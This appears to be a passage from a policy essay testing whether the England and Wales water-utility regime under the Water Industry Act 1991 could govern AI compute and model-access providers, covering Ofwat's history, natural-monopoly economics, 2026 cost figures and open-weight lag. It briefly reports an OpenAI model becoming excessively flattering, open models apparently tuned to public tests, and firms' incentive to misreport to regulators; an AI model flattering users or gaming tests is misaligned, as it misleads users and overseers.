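# Could the English water-utility model govern frontier AI compute and model-access providers?

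## The water model and the AI companies it would be applied to

Private companies supply the tap water and take away the sewage in England and Wales. A single company serves each region, so most customers cannot choose their supplier, and a public economic regulator, Ofwat, limits what the company may charge. Under the main statute, the UK Parliament's *Water Industry Act 1991*, each company holds a written appointment for a defined area, has legal duties that come with the appointment, and answers to Ofwat. In the original Act, the regulator was one person, the Director General of Water Services.

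In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments might license the companies that supply large-scale computing power for AI, and cited Ofwat as one example of such licensing. They did not develop the comparison. A legislature that wanted to act on it would need to know what each clause of the water statute does and what sort of companies it would be applied to.

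### How the water companies became private

According to Ofwat's *Water sector overview*, more than 1,000 bodies supplied water and around 1,400 dealt with sewage in 1945. Most were local authorities. In 1973 Parliament replaced this system with ten regional water authorities, public bodies whose boundaries roughly followed river catchments. Some private water companies, created by their own Acts of Parliament, carried on as before.

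The regional authorities had trouble paying for new works. They were funded by charges and government loans, within financial limits set by central government, while the public wanted and European legislation required higher environmental standards. Each authority also monitored releases into the rivers where it discharged its own treated sewage. Reforms in 1983 gave the authorities some access to private capital markets but did not significantly reduce pollution incidents, and there was little willingness to spend more public money.

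Ministers shelved a first privatisation plan in 1986, then privatised the ten water authorities under the Water Act 1989. The government moved the authorities' assets and staff into limited companies and floated the parent companies on the London Stock Exchange. It also wrote off a large amount of public debt, put in a one-off sum of public capital and granted tax allowances. The Act ended the authorities' self-policing by giving river monitoring to a separate public body.

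An AI statute would start from a different position. The state owned the regional water authorities and could set the rules before it sold them, so investors knew the rules when they bought shares. AI companies are already private, and a legislature would be imposing new duties on owners who did not buy on those terms. The older water companies are a closer precedent because they were already private when they came under the new regulators.

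The 1991 Act changed little of this because it is a consolidation Act, which gathers existing law into a single text with only minor amendments. Parliament passed several such Acts together. According to Ofwat, the Water Industry Act carried over the companies' powers and duties from the 1989 Act and defined the Director General's powers, while a separate Water Resources Act dealt with the environmental regulator. Section 1 of the Water Industry Act begins "There shall continue to be an officer" because the office had already existed for two years.

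Parliament has amended the Act repeatedly since. In 1999, for example, it removed the companies' right to disconnect households for non-payment, and in 2014 it widened competition for business customers. Anyone who copies the 1991 Act therefore has to choose between the original text and the one now in force, and on some points the two would give an AI company quite different obligations.

"English model" is shorthand, since the Act covers England and Wales. The law firm CMS notes in *Water Services Regulation Authority* (2026) that Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own economic regulators.

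### What an appointment does

Under the Act, an undertaker is a company appointed to provide water or sewerage services in an area. Either the responsible government minister (the Secretary of State) or, with the minister's consent, the Director General appoints the company by serving it with a written document that describes the area. One company may be appointed for both water and sewerage.

From that moment the company must perform every duty that statute imposes on an undertaker. It also gains an undertaker's powers, including the power to buy land compulsorily and to lay pipes in streets. The document also contains conditions, including one that limits prices. Parliament gave a very broad power to impose conditions, so a condition need not relate to supplying water or removing sewage.

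The minister must make sure that every area of England and Wales has a water undertaker and a sewerage undertaker at all times. An undertaker's appointment therefore ends only when a replacement appointment takes effect.

The term "licensed undertaker" is loose, although people in the industry, including Ofwat, commonly call the appointment a licence. The amended *Water Industry Act 1991* lists "relevant undertakers" and "licensed water suppliers" separately among those whom ministers must consult before issuing guidance to the regulator. Later reforms introduced these licensees, letting other companies compete for some customers. Ofwat points out that licensees are not tied to particular parts of the country.

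An ordinary licence allows the holder to do something that others may not, and the holder may usually stop doing it. An appointment under the 1991 Act obliges the company to provide a service, gives it public powers to do so, and keeps it in place until a successor takes over. A statute modelled on that Act would therefore impose heavier duties on AI companies than the licensing Heim and colleagues discussed.

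### Who does what

The 1989 reforms split the oversight of water among several bodies, and most of the jobs have survived even where the names have changed.

| Job | In 1991 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, legislation and standards | Secretary of State | The environment department (Defra) for England; the Welsh Government for Wales |
| Supplying water and removing sewage | The undertakers | The undertakers |
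| Prices, service and company finances | Director General of Water Services | Ofwat |
| Safety of drinking water | Drinking Water Inspectorate | Drinking Water Inspectorate |
| Rivers and discharges into them | National Rivers Authority | Environment Agency in England; Natural Resources Wales in Wales |
| Disputes over the regulator's decisions | Monopolies and Mergers Commission | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) |
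| Speaking for customers | Customer service committees | Consumer Council for Water |

The Drinking Water Inspectorate oversees whether water is fit to drink, and the economic regulator has no say in it. Companies test their own water, while the Inspectorate's staff check those tests and inspect the companies. This division of work between company and state is familiar from AI safety evaluations.

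The competition authority acts as a check on the regulator. Under section 12, a company's conditions could give it the right to dispute a decision of the Director General. If the company insisted, the Director General had to send the dispute to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, which decided it on the same statutory principles. The Commission's modern successor, the CMA, took up disputes over the price limits of five English companies for 2025 to 2030. As CMS reported, it provisionally found in October 2025 that they could seek to recover an extra 3%, or £556 million. An AI statute that copied the regulator but not the appeal body would leave out an important part of this model, in which the regulator's decisions are not always final.

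### A regulator on its way out

The office at the centre of the model has changed form once and is about to disappear.

- 1989: Parliament creates the Director General of Water Services, with the Office of Water Services (the original "Ofwat") as supporting staff.
- 1991: the Water Industry Act continues the office. The minister appoints the Director General for up to five years at a time, and may dismiss the holder only for incapacity or misbehaviour.
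- November 2003: in the *Water Act 2003*, Parliament provides for the abolition of the one-person office and for a corporate body, the Water Services Regulation Authority, to replace it.
- April 2006: the Authority takes over and keeps the name Ofwat.
- 21 July 2025: ministers announce, in the UK Government's *Ofwat to be abolished in biggest overhaul of water since privatisation*, that a single new regulator will take over the water functions of Ofwat, the Environment Agency, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and Natural England, the government's adviser on nature.
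- 20 January 2026: the environment department publishes its plans as a white paper, Defra's *A new vision for water* (2026).
- 25 November 2026: ministers say that the necessary Water Bill is "coming next year", in the Cabinet Office's *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities* (2026).

Ofwat remains in place in the meantime. There was still no bill at the start of December 2026, as the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, complained in *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*. A House of Commons committee wants the new framework running by 2030. In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee gave the merged regulator only tentative support and worried about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

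So the water model is being replaced in its own industry. How much that counts against using it for AI depends on which part is copied. Defra intends to keep private companies and is already preparing for the next price review, in 2029. But the white paper abandons the split among an economic, an environmental and a drinking-water regulator, which is the part of the 1989 settlement that the table above describes. A drafter who copied that split would need to explain why it would suit AI when the government has decided to give it up for water.

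Private ownership is less secure than the white paper alone suggests. The Commons committee wrote its report assuming the industry would remain privatised, and warned that some of its advice would lapse if the government reversed the privatisation. Three weeks later, the Cabinet Office announced that essential services would come "back into public control", but did not say how this would affect ownership of the water companies.

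Merging regulators is also slow. CMS cites Ofcom, the communications regulator, which combined five predecessors and took three years and two Acts of Parliament to create. A government that expects AI to look very different in three years might reasonably prefer to set up the right number of regulators from the start.

### The AI companies

Unlike water, which a single company supplies through a single network of pipes, a finished AI service depends on several kinds of business. Legislators would have to specify which of them the statute covers.

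The bottom layer consists of companies that make AI accelerators, chips specialised for the calculations that AI models need. Other companies install these chips in data centres. Heim and colleagues describe facilities that house tens of thousands of them. Because building on that scale is expensive, many AI developers rent computing power, or "compute", instead of owning it. People call this rental business the cloud. Its largest firms, the hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle.

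Model developers use the compute first to train a model, which means running it over very large amounts of data to set its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They or their customers then run the trained model to answer requests. Both activities need data centres, so a company that controls compute also has some control over a model for as long as the model runs on its machines.

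Users then reach the model by one of two routes. In the first, the developer keeps the parameters and sells use of the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. A company that sells access this way can refuse a customer, change the model overnight or close an account. In the second, the developer publishes the parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can then run this open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The nearest equivalent in water would be a company that gave every household its own spring, leaving no supply to meter or cut off. A household without a pump might still need to rent one, just as a user without enough hardware might need to rent it from a compute provider.

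Two of these businesses matter most for the comparison: compute providers, which make large-scale computing power available, and model-access providers, which sell the use of a model but keep the model itself. They need separate definitions. Heim and colleagues defined compute providers as companies that let customers run what they like on the hardware, and excluded services that offer only a ready-made model. Their definition would cover a cloud company that rents out machines for a training run, but not a chatbot subscription.

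The proposal does include companies that supply compute only to themselves, such as Meta. Otherwise, an AI company could escape the rules by describing its data centres as an internal matter. The water statute offers limited help here because it addresses companies that serve the public in an area, not companies that pump water for their own use.

The customers differ too. Water companies in England and Wales serve over 50 million consumers, nearly all of them small. Heim and colleagues had in mind compute customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. These customers are few and can bargain. Model-access providers look more like water companies, because they serve very large numbers of households and small firms on standard terms.

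#### One company in several layers

Although the layers are distinct in principle, the same companies often operate in several of them. Google designs AI chips, builds data centres for its own products, rents computing power to others and sells access to the models it trains. Other developers have partnered with cloud companies. When Heim and colleagues wrote in March 2024, OpenAI had a close partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had arrangements with both Amazon and Google. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into such partnerships that January. The details of these deals change, but the overlap is a lasting difficulty for anyone drafting an appointment that treats a company as only a compute provider.

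Ties between compute providers and AI developers also make enforcement harder. If governments ask providers to report on developers' activities, and the two are the same firm or close partners, both have a reason to misreport because both gain from rapid progress. Heim and colleagues regarded the incentive to collude as unusually strong and suggested outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, in time, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

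The regional water authorities of the 1970s had a similar conflict of interest, because they discharged into the rivers they monitored. In 1989 Parliament took the monitoring away from them, which it could do because the state owned both operations. Separating Google's data centres from its models would be far more contentious, and legislatures normally leave that kind of separation to competition law.

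### Where the comparison came from, and how far it went

Ofwat is a minor reference in Heim and colleagues' paper. They were chiefly interested in compute providers as intermediaries that would protect AI systems from theft, keep records, check on their customers and, if necessary, cut them off. Those tasks raised the question of who would oversee the providers. Heim and colleagues wrote that there "may also be a role" for licensing them, much as other operators of critical infrastructure are licensed, and cited an Australian government department, the California Energy Commission and Ofwat in support. They did not discuss appointments, price limits or what happens when a provider fails.

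Their example also doesn't fit their purpose well. They wanted licences to secure the infrastructure and make the checks on customers dependable, but Ofwat mostly works to ensure that charges are fair, service is decent and companies can fund their duties. The Drinking Water Inspectorate and the Environment Agency are better models if the aim is to stop dangerous things from passing through the network.

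The Act's rules on trade effluent, the liquid waste of factories and other businesses, are an even closer match. A business needs the sewerage undertaker's consent before it discharges such waste into a public sewer. The undertaker can attach conditions, and the business can appeal to the economic regulator. For the most hazardous categories, the minister has a power of review. A private company therefore does the initial screening of its own customers on the public's behalf, which is very nearly the role that Heim and colleagues wanted compute providers to have.

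These points don't rule out the economic side of the model. Heim and colleagues also wanted access to advanced compute to be equitable, and a company that can choose its customers and set its own prices may treat them unfairly even if its buildings are secure. But safety and fair dealing are separate reasons to regulate, and they may justify regulating different companies. A drafter working from the water statute would have to settle the following questions, roughly in this order, because each answer limits the options for the next.

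1. Is any layer of AI provision a natural monopoly, that is, a market which one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more? Regional appointments and price limits both lean on that premise.
2. Which companies should need an appointment, and for what, when a data centre can serve customers in another country and one firm may occupy four layers?
3. Should the regulator be a single official, a board or several bodies, and which of its duties should come first when they conflict?
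4. Whom must an appointed company supply, and whom must it refuse?
5. Should anyone limit its prices, and if so, from what measure of its costs?
6. What would count as a safe and adequate AI service, as "wholesome" counts for drinking water, and who would run the tests?
7. How should the regulator change the conditions as the technology changes, punish a breach, and keep the service running if the company collapses or has to be stopped?

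## Testing whether AI provision is a natural monopoly

A second water company in a town would have to dig up the same streets and lay a second set of mains to reach households that the first company could already supply. This duplication is the usual argument for giving one company the whole area and limiting what it may charge. If no layer of AI provision has costs of this kind, exclusive areas and price limits lose their main economic justification, although safety or fair treatment of customers might still justify other rules.

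Economists test for natural monopoly by comparing total costs. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which a single firm can produce a quantity Q. Cost is subadditive when

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of splitting Q into two parts, Q1 and Q2, that are both greater than zero. A market is a natural monopoly if this holds at the quantity customers want. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, adopt the same test, following the economist William Baumol, and argue that the market for general-purpose AI models does not have this structure.

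A market is a natural monopoly if one firm could supply it for less than several firms could, regardless of how many firms it has now. Four firms can therefore share a natural monopoly, and one firm can hold a market that isn't a natural monopoly, for instance because it bought its rivals.

### How much a second firm wastes

The simplest cost function for a natural monopoly is C(Q) = F + cQ, where F is the fixed cost a firm must pay before it can produce anything and c is the cost of each unit. One firm producing everything spends F + cQ. Two firms producing Q1 and Q2, which add up to Q, spend (F + cQ1) + (F + cQ2) = 2F + cQ. Two firms therefore spend F more than one, however they divide the customers.

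Any market with this cost function therefore passes the test if F is above zero, however small. The useful number is the waste as a share of what one firm would have spent, F / (F + cQ).

Suppose a town's water network costs £80 million a year to own and maintain, regardless of how much water flows through it, and treating and pumping the water costs another £20 million. One company would spend £100 million a year to supply the town. Two companies, each with a full network, would together spend £180 million, 80% more, to deliver the same water.

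Goldstein and Salib suppose, as rough figures, that training a model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 costs about $1 billion and running it for customers costs about $5 billion. One firm would spend $6 billion, while two firms serving the same customers would spend $7 billion between them, so duplicating the training adds about a sixth to the total. They compare these costs with revenue of more than $10 billion and conclude that fixed costs on this scale do not shut rivals out.

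That may well be right, but their example still passes the formal test, because $6 billion is less than $7 billion. They nearly concede this in a thought experiment about railways whose track halves in cost every eight months. They accept that a second line would "in some sense be deadweight loss", but reply that the loss would soon be too small to matter. The disagreement is therefore about how large the waste is, and whether competition lowers prices and improves models enough to make up for it.

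They also point to an exception that the simple formula leaves out. If a factory is full, a second firm may be able to build another one as cheaply as the first firm could, in which case having two owners adds no cost. This applies to data centres, which fill up. It hardly applies to a trained model, since a developer can copy the parameters to as many machines as it likes for almost nothing. The machines themselves can run out, and their cost belongs in cQ.

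A water main lasts for decades, so a company that has laid one faces little threat from newcomers. An AI developer, however, has to pay F again for each new generation of models. Competing developers therefore repeat the waste of duplicated spending with each generation, but each generation also gives another developer a chance to take the lead.

### The same sum with 2026 figures

The $1 billion in that example covers a training run but leaves out most of the research behind it. Anthropic's IPO prospectus allows a better estimate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and earned $16.286 billion in revenue. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of that compute went to research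 and development and less than a third to serving customers.

Suppose serving customers took a full third of the spending, about $3 billion, and the other $6 billion was fixed. One firm would then spend $9 billion, and two would spend $15 billion between them. Duplication would raise total spending by two thirds, which is four times the percentage increase in the earlier example and closer to the result for the invented water company than to that for a market where fixed costs barely matter.

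| | One firm | Two firms | Added by the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented water network | £100m | £180m | 80% |
| Goldstein and Salib's AI example | $6bn | $7bn | 17% |
| Anthropic's compute, first half of 2026 | $9bn | $15bn | 67% |

The same figures give a rough idea of how many such firms a market can support. If two identical companies shared Anthropic's first-half revenue, each would take in about $8.1 billion and spend about $7.5 billion on compute, before paying any staff. Four companies would each take in $4.1 billion and spend $6.7 billion on compute. Several frontier developers can exist because the actual market is much bigger than one company's sales.

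OpenAI's accounts support the same conclusion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, relying on a financial statement made public by the press, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Goldstein and Salib had the revenue about right, but the $6 billion of costs in their example is less than a fifth of the reported total.

Still, two thirds probably overestimates the waste. Some of the research went on ideas that failed, which a follower can skip, and some on models that did not yet exist. Two laboratories also duplicate each other less than two water mains do, because they try different things. Goldstein and Salib argue that leading experts disagree deeply about how to improve AI, and that the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies place large bets. The subadditivity test compares the cost of producing the *same* output by one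 firm or by several, so it does not count the value of a discovery that a single firm would have missed.

Research spending is also not fixed in the way the cost of a pipe is. A developer chooses how much to spend, partly in response to what its rivals spend. A monopoly could cut its research budget and look more efficient in its accounts, while customers waited longer for better models.

The waste also depends on how fast the market grows. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Revenue has grown faster. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to the third quarter, although quarterly growth had slowed to about 47%. At that pace,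 revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year. While revenue grows faster than compute spending, the market can support more rivals. If revenue growth slows and growth in research budgets does not, fewer firms will probably be able to afford to develop frontier models.

### Why some economists and lawyers expect monopoly

Tejas Narechania, a law professor, made the natural-monopoly argument in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), before ChatGPT was released. Training a system takes a lot of computation and answering each query takes little, so the average cost of an answer keeps falling as use grows. The first company to reach the market also collects new data from its customers, which it uses to improve its system and attract more customers. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman extended the analysis to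 chips and cloud computing, and proposed remedies that included utility-style regulation and publicly run alternatives.

Narechania conceded in 2022 that the fixed costs of software were modest next to those of a power plant and an electric grid, so competition between software firms wasted less. That concession is now outdated. Nolan reported that Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. Much of that will pay for serving customers and so isn't a fixed cost in the sense of F, but software developers no longer look small beside utilities.

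Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, drew a distinction that has held up better. They expected the most capable foundation models (large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses) to tend towards natural monopoly, and the models just behind them to face intense competition. They attributed the tendency towards monopoly to the high cost of training, economies of scope (one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can), the advantages of moving first, and the limited supply of talent, data and computing power. They thought the likely result was one leading producer or a handful, which governments might need to regulate "akin to public utilities", with reasonable prices, quality standards and equal access.

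Goldstein and Salib answer that the industry has changed since this literature was written. The literature they mean includes the 2023 paper, Korinek and Vipra's later article *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), and a RAND study by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*. They argue that all of these analyses came before two changes. First, developers began to improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Second, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how quickly a rival could follow the leaders with a model that anyone can download.

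### The reply: followers, data and variety

Goldstein and Salib argue mainly from the low cost of imitation. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on the training run for V3, a model that far outperformed GPT-4. Critics objected that the $5 million excludes the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but point out that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that later imitators can use DeepSeek's methods without paying to develop them again.

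They give two reasons why following the frontier should stay cheap. The first is an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. The second is the "scaling law", which relates a model's performance to the computation used to train it. Each further step in performance takes a much larger increase in computation, so a company that stops slightly short of the frontier saves a great deal.

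A follower close behind the leader gets only part of the benefit of the halving. At eight months per halving, waiting four months cuts the bill by about 29% and waiting six months by about 40%. If frontier training budgets also grow fourfold a year, as Anthropic's total compute spending has, then the frontier model of six months ago cost half as much to train as today's. Together, these effects mean that a follower six months behind needs roughly 30% of the leader's current budget. This is a rough estimate, and copying methods or training on a leader's outputs could lower it considerably. But it suggests that following near the frontier is still expensive, though much less so than leading, and that the cost rises with the leaders' budgets.

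Goldstein and Salib argue that reinforcement learning has made user data nearly irrelevant, because developers now need well-designed problems with checkable answers more than records of conversations. Too much training on users' preferences can also do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a model became excessively flattering. Their argument is strongest for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and weaker for long office tasks, where the customer may be the best judge of success. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area that closed laboratories could come to dominate, potentially by training directly on user feedback. That would bring back the loop that Narechania described.

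The last part of the reply is that customers want variety. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or use one for writing code and another for mathematics, and may pay for both even if one is cheaper or better on average. Goldstein and Salib argue that no firm can serve everyone in such a market. But the economies of scope that Vipra and Korinek describe favour a single firm, because one developer could train one expensive model and adapt it to each taste. In practice, variety may depend on rivals making different mistakes and having different ideas, rather than on one company being unable to afford several products.

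There is good evidence that AI providers compete today. Google invented the design behind modern language models and already had ample money and computing power, yet two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, overtook it. Prices are also under some pressure. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors that price cuts and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million. That is a modest amount, about 3.5% of its quarterly revenue of $17 billion.

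### How far behind the followers are

Everyone who has measured the lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones has found it short, but their estimates differ by a factor of three or four. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first public closed model to reach a given score on a common index and the release of an open-weight model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it was released on 4 November 2026. The lag then grows by a day each day until a stronger open model is released and shrinks it. None had been released by 3 December, when the lag was 93 days.

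Others measured different abilities. The research group Epoch AI used its own general index of capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured hacking skills, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the length of task a model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on tests whose questions are secret.

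| Measure | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Common index, latest leader | Raschka | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December 2026 |
| General capability index, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of task | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Hacking skills | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Secret tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

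The longer lag on secret tests suggests that some open-weight models score well on public tests partly because their developers prepared them for those tests. The shorter lag estimates may therefore understate how far these models trail. These estimates also compare only models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the gap between developers is larger than the gap between their released models.

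Even so, Goldstein and Salib's claim of about six months still held in late 2026, and it was cautious on most of these measures. AI customers can choose a much cheaper model that is four months behind, but water customers have no comparable alternative.

A lead of a few months can be worth a lot. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. So Anthropic, the leader, earns most of its revenue in roughly the period before free models of similar quality appear. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. It counts only four substantial providers of closed models through an API.

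The same 80% also shows that customers move to a new model within months, so a leader that falls behind can lose them quickly. Goldstein and Salib think this may be close to ideal. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which suggests that firms innovate most when they have enough competition to push them and enough temporary profit to reward them. On that view, a lead of several months provides a temporary reward, much as a very short patent would.

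### Could a lead start to compound?

All of this assumes that followers keep pace, which is now less certain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. Staff from METR, an outside evaluation group, spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and studied internal data on computing, staffing and test results.

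METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a central estimate of 1.9 times and a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

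A simple example shows why this matters for monopoly. Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader and both have been improving at the same rate. The leader then doubles its pace while the follower keeps to the old one. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old rate and the follower has made 12. With the original four-month gap, the follower is now 16 months of old-rate progress behind, which the leader covers in eight months. The lag has doubled to eight months, and it will keep growing if both continue at these rates.

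If the leader's better models then speed up its research again, the gap widens even faster. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. A company that reached superintelligence well before its rivals would not need a cost advantage to dominate the market.

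Followers may speed up too, because they can use AI in their own research, including models bought from the leader. Whether the open-weight lag is widening depends on the measure. By Raschka's measure, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, about a year after the acceleration began. But *How far behind are open models?* compares public and secret tests and finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and has been wider since. Neither set of figures would include progress that a laboratory keeps to itself.

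The size of the effect is also uncertain. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data were analysed. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders cannot check that reason, but it suggests that Anthropic thinks its methods would be useful to rivals and that they do not yet have all of them. Its prospectus treats the race as open. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails.

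A compounding lead would pose a different problem for legislators than a costly pipe network, because it would come from speed and could appear within a couple of years in a market that had looked competitive. A statute could address this by requiring a new market test at short intervals. Testing only every five years, as often as the water industry reviews prices, would be too slow.

### The four layers

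"AI" covers several businesses with different cost structures. Goldstein and Salib analyse only the market for models, setting aside chips and cloud computing, which they concede look substantially more concentrated. A statute for compute providers must also address those two markets.

**Chips.** Designing a leading AI chip is a large fixed cost that the designer spreads over every unit sold, much as a developer spreads the cost of training. Manufacturing is different because factories reach capacity, although each one is so expensive that few firms build them. Goldstein and Salib cite concentration deep in the supply chain at ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits on silicon, and TSMC, which manufactures chips for other companies. They take no position on whether this concentration will last. Nvidia's margins remain high, but AMD, Intel and Google are all trying to take business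 from it, and Anthropic's contracts suggest that at least Google is succeeding. In *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*, Parekh (2026) counts more than $160 billion in those contracts for Google-designed chips supplied by the chip company Broadcom.

**Cloud computing.** Most of the cost of a data centre rises with its size. Doubling capacity takes about twice the chips, power and buildings, so splitting it between two owners duplicates relatively little. Large providers do save by buying in bulk and spreading the cost of their software, but these savings are much smaller than those from having a single pipe network. Parekh lists Anthropic's planned spending as $111 billion with Google Cloud, $110 billion with Amazon Web Services, $31 billion with Microsoft, and up to $86 billion with the smaller firms Nscale and Lambda. Having five suppliers would be unusual for a customer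 of a natural monopoly. Anthropic is also developing its own dedicated infrastructure, an option few water customers have.

Competition authorities have still found problems in cloud computing. In the July 2025 final decision of its cloud services market investigation, the CMA found that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each received 30 to 40% of UK customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year, which the CMA attributed partly to technical obstacles and the fees providers charge for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms made some Microsoft software more expensive to run on rival clouds. The decision recommended that the CMA consider both companies for "strategic market status", a designation that allows it to impose tailored rules on a powerful digital firm.

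In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff warned in a January 2025 report that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for a developer to change cloud provider and could affect other developers' access to computing power. In OpenAI's accounts, for example, payments to Microsoft made up close to half of 2025 costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Both authorities described weak competition among firms that could compete harder, and neither concluded that one cloud company could serve everyone more cheaply than several.

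The CMA's findings cover cloud services in general, including ordinary storage and business software. A developer that rents tens of thousands of AI chips has more bargaining power than a typical customer and can split its work among several suppliers, so the switching figure may not describe the frontier compute market well.

**Training** is the strongest candidate for natural monopoly, because nearly all the cost comes before the first sale and copying a trained model is almost free. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, the waste from duplicated training looks large. The main reasons to tolerate duplication are fast followers and the value of independent research.

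**Model access.** The cost of running a model for customers rises roughly in proportion to use, and several firms can compete to serve the same open-weight model. For a closed model, only the developer and the partners it chooses can sell access, so customers are exposed to any market power that comes from training. The water industry offers a partial parallel. Parliament opened the retail market for business customers to competition, so several retailers can sell water delivered through one company's pipes.

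### Different faults need different remedies

A market can have high prices or few suppliers for several reasons, and treating them all as natural monopoly would lead to some serious mistakes.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Usual remedy | Where it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural monopoly | One firm could serve everyone at a much lower total cost | Accept one supplier and control its prices and quality | Possibly frontier training |
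| Oligopoly | A few firms have power over prices, though others could enter without great waste | Merger control, action against collusion, help for new entrants | Chips, cloud and closed frontier models |
| Scarce capacity | Demand has outrun construction and suppliers are full | More building, with rules for sharing what exists in the meantime | Advanced chips and data centres |
| Switching costs | Better or cheaper rivals exist but customers stay put | Portable data, common standards, limits on exit fees | Cloud computing |

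At present, scarcity is the condition most easily mistaken for monopoly. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute from its multi-year deals, and blamed this for much of its third-quarter loss. Some premium for short contracts is normal in any rental market, but a large one suggests that spare machines are hard to find. Merging the suppliers would not produce more machines, and a strict price limit could worsen the shortage by discouraging the construction that would end it.

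Appointing a single supplier would do even more harm in an oligopoly, where it would create the monopoly that the regulator would then have to control. Goldstein and Salib object to utility-style price and quality regulation of AI models on related grounds, fearing that it would slow innovation. They also quote a standard textbook's complaint that such regulation often outlasts the natural monopoly. Railways, for example, were still regulated this way after lorries arrived. The water statute creates the same risk because an undertaker's appointment ends only when a replacement appointment takes effect.

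Frontier training would be an awkward natural monopoly to regulate on the water model even if the case for it were stronger. A water company's fixed costs are tied to one region, so England and Wales can have several regional monopolies, and Ofwat can compare them with one another. Because a trained model's fixed costs are not tied to any region, giving each region a different developer would repeat the cost of training in every one, which is the waste that a monopoly is supposed to avoid.

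## Deciding which companies need an appointment

Each water appointment covers a geographic area. Under section 6 of the Act, as amended, a limited company may become "the water undertaker or sewerage undertaker for any area of England and Wales". Each area has one undertaker of each kind.

General law sets the duties and powers that come with an appointment, so Parliament can change what every water company must do without amending any appointments. Rules for one company go into the conditions of its appointment under section 11. The minister or regulator may include any conditions that seem "requisite or expedient" in the light of their own statutory duties. A condition may also require payments to the government or expire on a set date.

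Because the minister must keep every area covered, the state cannot turn down all the candidates. It can replace one company with another, for the whole area or part of it, by the procedure in sections 8 and 9:

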